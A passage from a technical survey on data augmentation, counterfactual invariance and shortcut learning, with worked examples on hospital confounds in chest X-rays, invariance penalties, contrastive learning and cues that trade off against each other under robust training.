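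Small edits also leave most words unchanged, so the premise and hypothesis still share much of their vocabulary. Heavy overlap was already associated with entailment in the original data, and the edits strengthened that link. Joshi and He tested the effect on models using sentence pairs that overlap heavily but are not entailments. Models trained with or without the edits scored below 10%, so the test couldn't show whether the edits had made them worse.

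Longer rewrites can add variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite whole passages with the opposite sentiment, keeping them similar to the originals but allowing much larger changes than a swapped word. In some settings, sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on human edits, on both familiar and new kinds of text. Larger rewrites can change more of the features that express sentiment, but they also change more of the unrelated wording. If the language model tends to use stock phrases in positive passages, a classifier can learn those phrases instead of the sentiment.

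## When an edit stands in for changing the cause

The factor a model should ignore is often a cause outside the input, such as the sentiment behind a review or the hospital where an X-ray was taken. One cause can leave several traces in the input, and an edit may remove only one of them. A model that ignores the edited trace can still respond to the cause through the others.

### One hospital, two traces

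In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an area under the curve of 86.1, where 50 is chance.

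A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

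The same happened within Mount Sinai, where the emergency department used a different make of scanner. Its images carried distinctive printed text, and the archive stored them with light and dark reversed. Erasing the text would leave light and dark reversed.

A linear example shows how much this matters. Let $y$ be $1$ for pneumonia and $-1$ for healthy lungs. In the training set, all the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and all the healthy patients from another. The hospital determines a printed tag, $t = y$, and the image contrast, $k = y + \eta$. The lungs give a weaker signal, $b = y + \varepsilon$. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.

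The table shows the weights that minimise squared error under three kinds of training, with a very strong consistency loss in the last two. The last column gives accuracy on patients for whom the hospital alone would predict the wrong diagnosis.

| Training | Tag | Contrast | Lungs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tag erased | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 9% |
| Hospital changed, so tag and contrast both change | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 84% |

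Erasing the tag makes the model completely invariant to the tag, as intended. But the model moves most of its weight to the contrast, whose entries in that edit's penalty matrix are all zero.

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) list both text markers and differences in contrast processing among the features that can reveal where an X-ray came from. Their classifier told four public collections apart with near-perfect accuracy. Cropping doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models that distinguish COVID-19 from pneumonia still used clues to the data source after the images were cropped to the lungs.

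### Invariance to the cause

Veitch and colleagues define the stronger property directly. Let $Z$ be the factor to ignore, here the hospital, and let $X(z)$ be the image that would have resulted if the hospital had been $z$ and everything else the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except in cases with zero probability. Training on erased tags enforces only $f(x) = f(t(x))$, where $t(x)$ is the image without its tag.

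Veitch and colleagues split the input by what the factor affects:

- $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that $Z$ does not affect, such as the patient's anatomy.
- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part that $Z$ may affect but that has no causal link to the label $Y$, such as the tag.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part with causal links to both. For example, the darkness of an infected patch depends on the infection and on the hospital's exposure settings.

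They proved that if $Z$ is discrete, as hospital is, a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on $X_Z^\perp$. The parts of $X$ don't have to be regions of the image. Contrast affects the same pixels that show the lungs, so no mask could separate contrast from the lungs.

### Two causal directions, two penalties

Since nobody observes counterfactual inputs, Veitch and colleagues looked for a pattern that a counterfactually invariant model must show in ordinary data. They show in Theorem 3.2 that the pattern depends on whether the label causes the input or vice versa.

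If the label causes the input, as when pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, the model's output must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y.$$

If the input causes the label, as when the text of a review leads readers to vote it helpful, the pattern depends on why $Z$ predicts the label. A hidden common cause is one possibility. For example, books may attract both warmer reviews and more generous voters than clothes do. With a common cause and no selection, the output must be independent of $Z$ overall:

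$$f(X) \perp Z.$$

The link can also come from how the data were selected, for instance if a collection includes only products with many reviews. If there is no hidden common cause and the association is purely spurious, the condition is again $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. "Purely spurious" means that once $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are known, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

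Each pattern has a matching penalty, which training adds to the ordinary loss. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. When $Y$ and $Z$ each take two values, the penalties are

$$\text{marginal} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0),\; P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1)\big),$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y=0}^{1} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0,Y{=}y),\; P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1,Y{=}y)\big).$$

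Neither penalty needs edited copies, but the trainer has to know $Z$, or a proxy for it, for each training example.

The marginal penalty can penalize a model for correct predictions. A perfect pneumonia detector would flag 34.2% of Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of their NIH images, and the marginal penalty pushes those two rates together. If they become equal, the error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 percentage points. The conditional penalty compares sick patients with sick patients and healthy patients with healthy patients, so it is zero for a perfect detector.

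With the book reviews, the problem is reversed. Suppose a model scores reviews only by how informative they are. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, the negative ones come less often from books. Voters outside books are stricter, so these reviews had to be more informative to be voted helpful. The model's scores therefore differ by sentiment within the helpful group, and the conditional penalty penalizes this real difference.

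Even the matching penalty can remove too much. Veitch and colleagues assume that $X_Z^\perp$ is statistically independent of $Z$ apart from the link through the label. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which the hospital used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. If its pneumonia patients were more severely ill, the conditional penalty would penalize the model for using signs of severity.

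### What the observable pattern leaves open

A model can satisfy both independence conditions even if its prediction for every patient depends on the hospital. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are women, and sex is unrelated to pneumonia. A model that flags women at Mount Sinai and men at NIH flags half the sick patients and half the healthy patients at each hospital. Both penalties are zero, but changing the hospital would reverse the prediction for every patient.

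The penalties compare distributions of outputs, whereas counterfactual invariance requires each individual's output to stay the same when the factor changes. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) calculates how large this gap can be in the simplest case, where a two-valued factor directly affects a two-valued output. If the output is positive with probability $p$ at both values of the factor, the share of individuals whose output would stay the same can lie anywhere from $|1-2p|$ to 1. So if a model flags 10% of patients at each hospital, changing the hospital would leave the output the same for at least 80% of all patients, but if it flags half, the output could change for every patient.

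They proved more generally that no set of independence conditions alone sets a lower limit on this share. Newer penalties that target only independence have the same limitation. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a penalty that, under certain conditions, is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. The paper tests it on counterfactual-invariance benchmarks and on image tasks with a "cheat" variable that is visible during training.

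Fawkes and Evans also found that when all the variables are discrete, for almost every causal model, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that $Z$ does not affect. If $Z$ affects every variable, the function has to be constant. Their proof doesn't cover continuous variables, so it doesn't show that an invariant function of an X-ray must be constant, even though a scanner affects every pixel. In the linear example above, subtracting the tag from the contrast cancels the hospital's effect exactly. Fawkes and Evans leave open how common such exceptions are.

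### What invariance guarantees in a new setting

Counterfactual invariance is useful mainly because the link between $Z$ and the label may change after training. Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues compares a training distribution with a target distribution that has the same causal structure and overall label frequencies. The two may differ only in the hidden common cause or the selection that links $Y$ to $Z$.

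Under squared error or cross-entropy, the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest expected loss in training then also has the lowest expected loss of any counterfactually invariant model in the target. The theorem applies in any of these cases:

- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes only from selection.
- The input causes the label, the association is purely spurious, it comes only from a hidden common cause, and $X_Z^\perp$ and that common cause have separate, additive effects on the label.

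A model that isn't invariant may do better in the target, because an invariant model doesn't use $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ even when it would help everywhere. A second theorem shows that the invariant model has the lowest worst-case loss of all models if the association is also purely spurious and every observed value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label.

The theorem's requirement of equal label frequencies limits its use for hospitals. It doesn't cover the change in Zech and colleagues' data, where the pneumonia rate was about 10% in the pooled training images and 1.0% in the outside test images from Indiana.

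Their experiments do show why the link matters. When they sampled the training data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the area under the curve was 73.9 on new images from those hospitals and 73.2 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the area under the curve rose to 89.9 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 64.1 on the Indiana images.

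### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT on several text datasets. In one, they added an artificial cue to Amazon clothing reviews by attaching a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" when $Z = 1$. The task was to predict the review's score, which agreed with $Z$ in 30% of the training examples. Because the score causes the text, the conditional penalty is the one that matches the causal structure.

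They then switched the suffix in each test review. With the conditional penalty, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

For a more natural cue, they used sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, where the label causes the text. They tested the models by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions more stable in both tasks, while the marginal penalty made them less stable in the category task. Swapping adjectives is itself a stand-in for changing the reviewer's sentiment, which a reviewer can also express through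 sarcasm or by describing a refund.

The matching penalty also helped when the link between sentiment and label changed. Sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time in the training data. When they agreed 80% of the time in the test data, a model trained without a penalty predicted helpfulness worse than chance. Models with a low value of the matching penalty kept much steadier accuracy across test sets but lost some accuracy on data like the training set.

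On natural language inference, where negation words were the misleading cue, the conditional penalty substantially raised worst-group accuracy, but the marginal penalty did not. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

### Edits that guess the cause

Enforcing counterfactual invariance with edited examples avoids the gap between distributions and individuals, but the editor has to know how changing the cause would have changed each input. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show how a reasonable guess can fail. In their example, a model should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and one in ten is sarcastic. A sarcastic reviewer writes in a positive tone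 about a disliked product and in a neutral tone about a liked one.

Given a review with a positive tone, an editor assumes that the writer is straightforward and liked the product, so the editor gives the edited copy a negative tone. But if the writer was sarcastic and disliked the product, the counterfactual has a neutral tone. Training on the editor's copies makes the model treat positive and negative tones alike but doesn't constrain its response to neutral reviews.

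Mouli and colleagues proved that editing under the most likely explanation never enforces a stronger invariance than editing under all possible explanations, and can enforce a strictly weaker one. They propose sampling several explanations in proportion to their probability, or giving human editors all the likely ones. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) puts more information into the edit. It combines a language model with knowledge of the causal structure and auxiliary data to write counterfactual clinical notes, which are meant to improve classifiers that lose accuracy when moved between hospitals.

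### Content is whatever the edits leave unchanged

Contrastive training uses edits without labels. It trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, to give similar outputs for edited copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves what such an encoder can recover.

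They describe an image as $x = f(c, s)$, where $f$ now stands for the process that produces the image, $c$ is the content, which edits never change, and $s$ is the style, which edits may change. An edited copy, $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$, is then a counterfactual in which someone intervened on the style and kept the content as it was. Content may influence style, but not the reverse.

The encoder $g$ minimises

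$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how widely the outputs spread over the available range. The first term stops the encoder from using any style that the edits change. The second rewards it for preserving as much of everything else as possible. At the minimum, $g(x)$ contains all the information in $c$ and nothing more, although it may scramble the separate content factors together.

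The proof assumes that:

- the process $f$ is smooth and reversible, so no two combinations of content and style give the same image;
- the factors are continuous, and almost every combination of them can occur;
- every style factor has some chance of changing, including by small amounts in any direction;
- the encoder's output has as many dimensions as the content;
- training has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoder.

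A nuisance factor that the edits never vary counts as content. An encoder trained on X-rays with edits that erase the tags but leave the contrast unchanged would therefore learn to encode the contrast. This is worse than what happens with a consistency loss, which doesn't penalise encoding the contrast, because the entropy term rewards it. If the edits also alter something the task needs, such as the faint haze of early pneumonia, that feature counts as style and the encoder discards it.

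In a simulation with five content factors and five style factors, the encoder's output explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It explained 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when content influenced style. Predicting the hospital from an encoder's output therefore doesn't prove that the encoder uses traces of the hospital, because signs of disease may predict the hospital too.

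The results for images were less orderly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight and tested which factors they could recover from the encoder. Guessing would give a class accuracy of 14%. The other columns show the share of variation explained.

| Change between copies | Class accuracy | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
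| Small crops | 14% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Rendering the scene again with new hues | 100% | 0.91 | 0.00 |

With crops alone, the encoder preserved the background hue, which crops never change, and lost the object's class. Adding colour distortion removed that shortcut. Rendering the scene again with new hues preserved the class perfectly, but distorting the colours of the finished image did not. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that colour distortion introduces kinds of variation that the original scenes lacked, so the encoder can preserve some new regularity instead of the class.

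One response is to generate edits that imitate the real cause more closely. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) used a causal image generator to produce training pairs with realistic differences between scanners. Across five collections of chest X-rays and mammograms, encoders trained on these pairs were more robust to scanner changes than encoders trained with standard edits. The benefit was largest for scanners that were rare in the training data.

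### Choosing edits that simulate an intervention

An edit to a finished image can replace a change in its cause only if both lead to the same result. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state this as an equation. Let $h_d$ be the features caused by the domain, such as the hospital, let $h_y$ be the features caused by the label, and let $f_X$ be the process that combines them into an image. The edit must satisfy

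$$\text{aug}(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(\text{do}(h_d), h_y),$$

where $\text{do}(h_d)$ means setting the domain's features from outside, in this case at random. Rotating a picture of a digit satisfies the equation if the domains differ only in the angle of the digits.

To choose edits, Ilse and colleagues train a classifier to identify each image's domain, applying one type of edit at a time to the training images. They select the edit that gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on validation images, along with any others that do about equally well. They then train the real model with the selected edits.

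| Test | Ordinary training | Selected edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The result on coloured digits is close to the maximum possible, which is limited because a quarter of the labels in that dataset are deliberately wrong. Using every edit at once did much worse than using only the selected ones. Random rotations alone caused a large drop on the photographs and drawings, even though a rotated dog is still a dog. This is probably because animals and people usually appear upright and the model uses their orientation.

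An imperfect edit can still help. In a simulation with five domain features and five label features, adding noise to all five domain features worked as well as training on the label features alone. Even when the noise affected some label features, the model did better than one trained ordinarily, as long as the noise covered at least three domain features.

For the X-rays, this method would probably reject erasing the tag, since most regions of the image reveal the hospital without it. But the lowest accuracy is not always the right target. Suppose an edit removed every trace of the hospital and left only the disease. With equal numbers of images from Mount Sinai and NIH, a classifier could guess "Mount Sinai" for every case of pneumonia and "NIH" for the rest, and be correct about two thirds of the time. To lower accuracy to 50%, the edit would have to hide the pneumonia too.

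The same caution applies to using such a classifier to check preprocessing, as *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) does for three collections of mammograms. All the images are normalised, cropped and aligned in the same way, so a classifier that can still identify the collection must be using differences that survived these steps. Those differences may come from the scanner, but they may also be real differences between the patients.

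### Separating one factor from another

Contrastive training is guaranteed to recover content only as a block, not as separate factors. An encoder that records an object's horizontal and vertical position satisfies this guarantee, and so does one that records their sum and difference. Smith (2026) proves in *Variance Fingerprints* that edits can separate such factors if the edits make each factor vary by a different, known amount.

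Each image $i$ has a recorded edit strength $s_i$, which controls how widely its edited copies vary around a fixed average. For example, the horizontal position could have variance $e^{s_i}$ and the vertical position $e^{2s_i}$. The sum and difference of the two positions then have a covariance proportional to $e^{s_i} - e^{2s_i}$, which is zero only when $s_i = 0$. An encoder that must keep its outputs uncorrelated for every image therefore can't output the sum and difference. If both variances were $e^{s_i}$, the covariance would always be zero and the ambiguity would remain.

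The theorem assumes that the factors are Gaussian and independent for each image, that the image determines them exactly, and that the averages and strengths vary enough across images. In simulations, the method recovered the separate factors almost perfectly. On simple pictures of moving shapes, it matched factors to individual outputs better than the comparison methods, but the edits had to target factors the experimenter already knew.

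Other work uses natural differences between domains instead of designed edits. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) gives conditions for separating content from style across several domains without assuming that the two are statistically independent. This matters for hospital data, where disease severity and scanner type often go together. The theorem still requires the styles to differ enough between domains, so if every hospital used the same contrast settings, we could not tell from their data that contrast is style.

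## Ignoring too much, and moving to another cue

A model can learn exactly the invariance its training edits define and still get worse. If some of the edits change the correct answer, the model learns to ignore information the answer depends on. If the edits change one spurious cue but not another, errors caused by the second cue can increase.

### When an edit changes the right answer

Suppose the edits may change an image by any amount up to a limit $\varepsilon$. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares this limit with $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest change that makes people assign image $x$ to a different class. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, at least one allowed edit changes the correct label, but the model is still trained to give the old one. If $\varepsilon$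 is smaller, the model may still be sensitive to larger changes that leave the correct label the same.

For photographs, no single limit on perturbation size avoids both problems. For example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change an image as much, measured by the sum of squared pixel differences, as adding random noise that people barely notice. Finding a distance measure without this flaw is provably as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could give each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

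A simplified version of their theoretical model shows what training does when the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is too large. The sign of a feature $x_1$ defines the label $y = \pm1$, and $x_1 = 0.5y$ in the training data. A second feature, $x_2$, equals $y$ in 95% of examples and $-y$ in the rest. Training changes each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, in whichever way most increases the loss, and keeps the original label.

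| Model | Accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | Accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uses $x_1$ | 100% | 0% |
| Uses $x_2$ | 95% | 95% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, an edit can move $x_1$ from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true label to −1. The first model correctly changes its prediction, but training counts this as an error and selects the second model. That model ignores the only feature that defines the label and relies on a spurious cue.

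Ordinary training can also produce excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could change the class content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing a network's internal activations. They traced this invariance partly to the standard cross-entropy loss.

A year later, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for robustness can make the problem worse. Their simplest example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most noise below 0.5, but it also removes a grey stroke of brightness 0.49 that turns a 1 into a 4.

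To find such failures in trained models, they started with a test digit, such as an 8, and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They copied only the patches needed to turn the 8 into, say, a 3. The successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second version moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most a fixed amount. Neither version used the model under test, so the same images could test many models.

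Tramèr and colleagues showed 100 edited digits of each kind to 40 human judges. At least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label for 55 of the images with a few changed pixels. They did so for 21 of the images in which every pixel could change by up to 0.3, and for 37 when the limit was 0.4. The table shows how often models agreed with people on the images whose label had changed.

| Model | Few pixels | Every pixel, 0.3 | Every pixel, 0.4 |
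|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on worst-case noise of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained on worst-case noise with limited squared size | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Some of these edits exceed the limits the robust models were designed for, and the 0.3 column rests on very few images. The choice of ordinary model also matters, because the one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel images and none of the other images, which makes the robust models look much less unusual. Within the 2020 study, however, the pattern also held across a series of models that differed only in the strength of the training noise. Models trained with stronger noise agreed less with people.

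The failure also occurs in a model with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of test digits, the model provably keeps the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic edits at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one author edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the correct label never changes within the limit.

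These models still do well on ordinary test digits because all the digits in the dataset are centred and cleanly drawn. Few if any training examples therefore contradict the excessive invariance, and simple features predict the class better than they would outside the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset and survives noise of 0.4.

Adding small rotations and shifts to the noise during training increased agreement with people, but models trained against large noise still did worse than the ordinary model. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error after training on label-preserving and label-changing edits together. Training on one type of edit and then the other worked less well. People labelled the edits because the automatic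 method had mislabelled some of them.

A newer experiment found a loss similar to the one on digits in a graph transformer. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained the transformer to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a graph, a task an algorithm can solve exactly. Attaching extra points through a single link can't alter the answer for the original links, but attaching them through two links can. Training for invariance to the first edit reduced wrong changes from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method. But the model also responded to fewer of the attachments that did change the answer, down from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Its accuracy on unedited graphs of the same size barely changed.

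The task can be done without this loss. When Dong and Qin ran the conventionally trained network separately on each part of the graph that a single link or point could not cut off, the wrong changes disappeared and the useful responses remained.

### Accuracy lost in particular classes

An edit can also preserve the label for most classes and change it for a few. Random cropping cuts out part of a photograph and enlarges it to full size. In 2022, Balestriero and colleagues found that strong cropping raises average accuracy on ImageNet but can lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20 percentage points compared with milder cropping.

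Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain how this happens. They trained ResNet-50 networks with different minimum crop sizes, down to the usual 8% of the picture. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". ImageNet also has a "wheel" class, so the network learns to classify some pictures of wheels as "car".

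Much of the reported harm came from ambiguous labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, and cropping can change which acceptable label the network predicts. For the 50 classes with the largest losses, strong cropping reduced average accuracy by 5 points under the original labels, but by only 1 point when any plausible label counted as correct. Accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but strong cropping gave the best result for that class when any plausible label counted. Even under this more lenient scoring, 37 classes lost more than 4 points.

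Balestriero and colleagues had tried cropping only images from the classes that benefited from it, but accuracy on the other classes still fell. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this remedy changes the wrong class. To protect "wheel", the trainer has to crop cars less tightly, because a tight crop of a car can show only a wheel but still be labelled "car". Choosing crops in this way raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%. They also confirmed their findings with a vision transformer and with other augmentations, including mixup and colour changes.

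Another approach adjusts training to keep the classes' accuracies closer together. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of class accuracies, and reports that the range widened less with its method in tests on five datasets.

### Why worst-case noise can favour the background

In the two-feature example, training against noise that was too strong moved the model onto a spurious cue. The same can happen when the noise is too weak to change any label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a linear model with genuine and spurious features. For one example with target $y$, the worst squared error under noise of size $\varepsilon$ is

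$$\big(\lvert y - w\cdot x\rvert + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_q$ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on how the noise is limited. Training therefore favours models with small weights, and a model can make its weights smaller by spreading them over more features.

Suppose a genuine feature and a spurious one both equal the label, $\pm1$. A weight of 1 on the genuine feature gives the same output as a weight of 0.5 on each. If the spurious feature is $\pm2$ instead, a weight of 0.5 on the genuine feature and 0.25 on the spurious one also gives that output. The table shows how far worst-case noise can shift each model's output, in units of $\varepsilon$.

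| Limit on the noise | Genuine feature only | Both features, same scale | Both features, spurious one doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Largest change in any feature | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Under the first two limits, applying more noise to one feature leaves less for the other, so a model that uses the background as well as the bird is harder to disturb. Under the third limit, noise on one feature doesn't reduce the noise available for the other, so a second feature helps only if it is larger in scale. The spurious feature is sometimes wrong, and training balances the resulting errors against the gain in robustness.

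Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with a limit on the perturbation's squared size and half with a limit on the change to each pixel. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy dropped when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten models with the squared limit and five of the ten with the per-pixel limit. For a ResNet-50 trained on the strongest noise with the squared limit, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, where they retrained only the last layer, the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds grew in all ten models with the squared limit and six of the ten with the per-pixel limit.

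Another of their experiments went in the opposite direction, training networks without adversarial noise on CIFAR-10 images given a slight colour shift that predicted the class. The better the colour predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation.

These results are consistent with the gains that Heo and colleagues got from worst-case noise. Their noise affected only the masked cue, so it made the cue less reliable without changing the genuine feature, whereas noise over the whole image disturbs both.

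The effect also depends on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that noise with a per-feature limit can reduce reliance on a spurious feature if the feature is only moderately correlated with the label. It can do so even when the correlation is strong if the genuine feature separates the classes more clearly. The evidence comes from linear models on synthetic data, so it qualifies the theory more than it does the measurements on ResNets.

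### Covering one cue and exposing another

Waterbirds has a single planted cue, so it can't show what happens to a second one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, which has two. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background and another object to the car's right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds and objects, such as forest roads and cows, in the same proportions. The two cues are independent within each type of car, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the training pictures (20 out of 8,000).

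Li and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by how far accuracy drops when that cue misleads and the other still helps. The baseline is average accuracy weighted by the training proportions, which was 97.6% for ordinary training. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
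| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Chang and colleagues' fills | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, after one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO shows the pattern most clearly. With labels for one cue, it more than halved the loss from that cue but more than doubled the loss from the other. In these tests, CutMix tripled the loss from backgrounds, while mixup alone slightly reduced both losses. CutMix is therefore a more likely cause than mixup of the losses that Roder and Schweighofer saw when they combined the two with colour changes. Li and colleagues also list Chang and colleagues' fills among the methods that amplified a cue,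 but the increase of 0.7 points is too small to matter much next to a fall of 50 points when both cues mislead.

Just Train Twice works without cue labels, so it uses the mistakes of a briefly trained network to guess which examples contradict a cue. The result depends on when that network's training stops. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two, both figures were about 71%. An early stop therefore exposes mainly the background cue, and the object becomes easier to detect with more training.

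Li and colleagues also found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the model labelled many of the pictures "carton". Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. This is weak evidence of displacement, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so six points is three pictures, and the watermark's effect on overall accuracy grew by just half a point.

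Larger models had some of the same problems. One vision transformer trained on 3.6 billion images lost 19.8 points on artistic renderings, compared with 50.4 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. But with only a new last layer, it lost 10.4 points on random backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet model. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the background loss fell to 4.4. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, relied less on every cue tested than an ordinary network of similar size. The watermark still reduced its accuracy by more than 4 points, probably because its training data also contain watermarked cartons.

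### A wider gap without more reliance

In Alavi's explanation, the model doesn't increase its weight on the second cue. The theory covers logistic regression with cues that are independent given the label. Each feature adds its log-odds to the evidence when it points to the right label and subtracts them when it points to the wrong one.

A cue that is right 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars, has log-odds of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$. Suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time, which gives 2.2. The table shows the total evidence for the correct answer when the shape is right. A negative total means an error.

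| Cues covered by edits | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 | −3.7 |
| Background | 5.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Background and object | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

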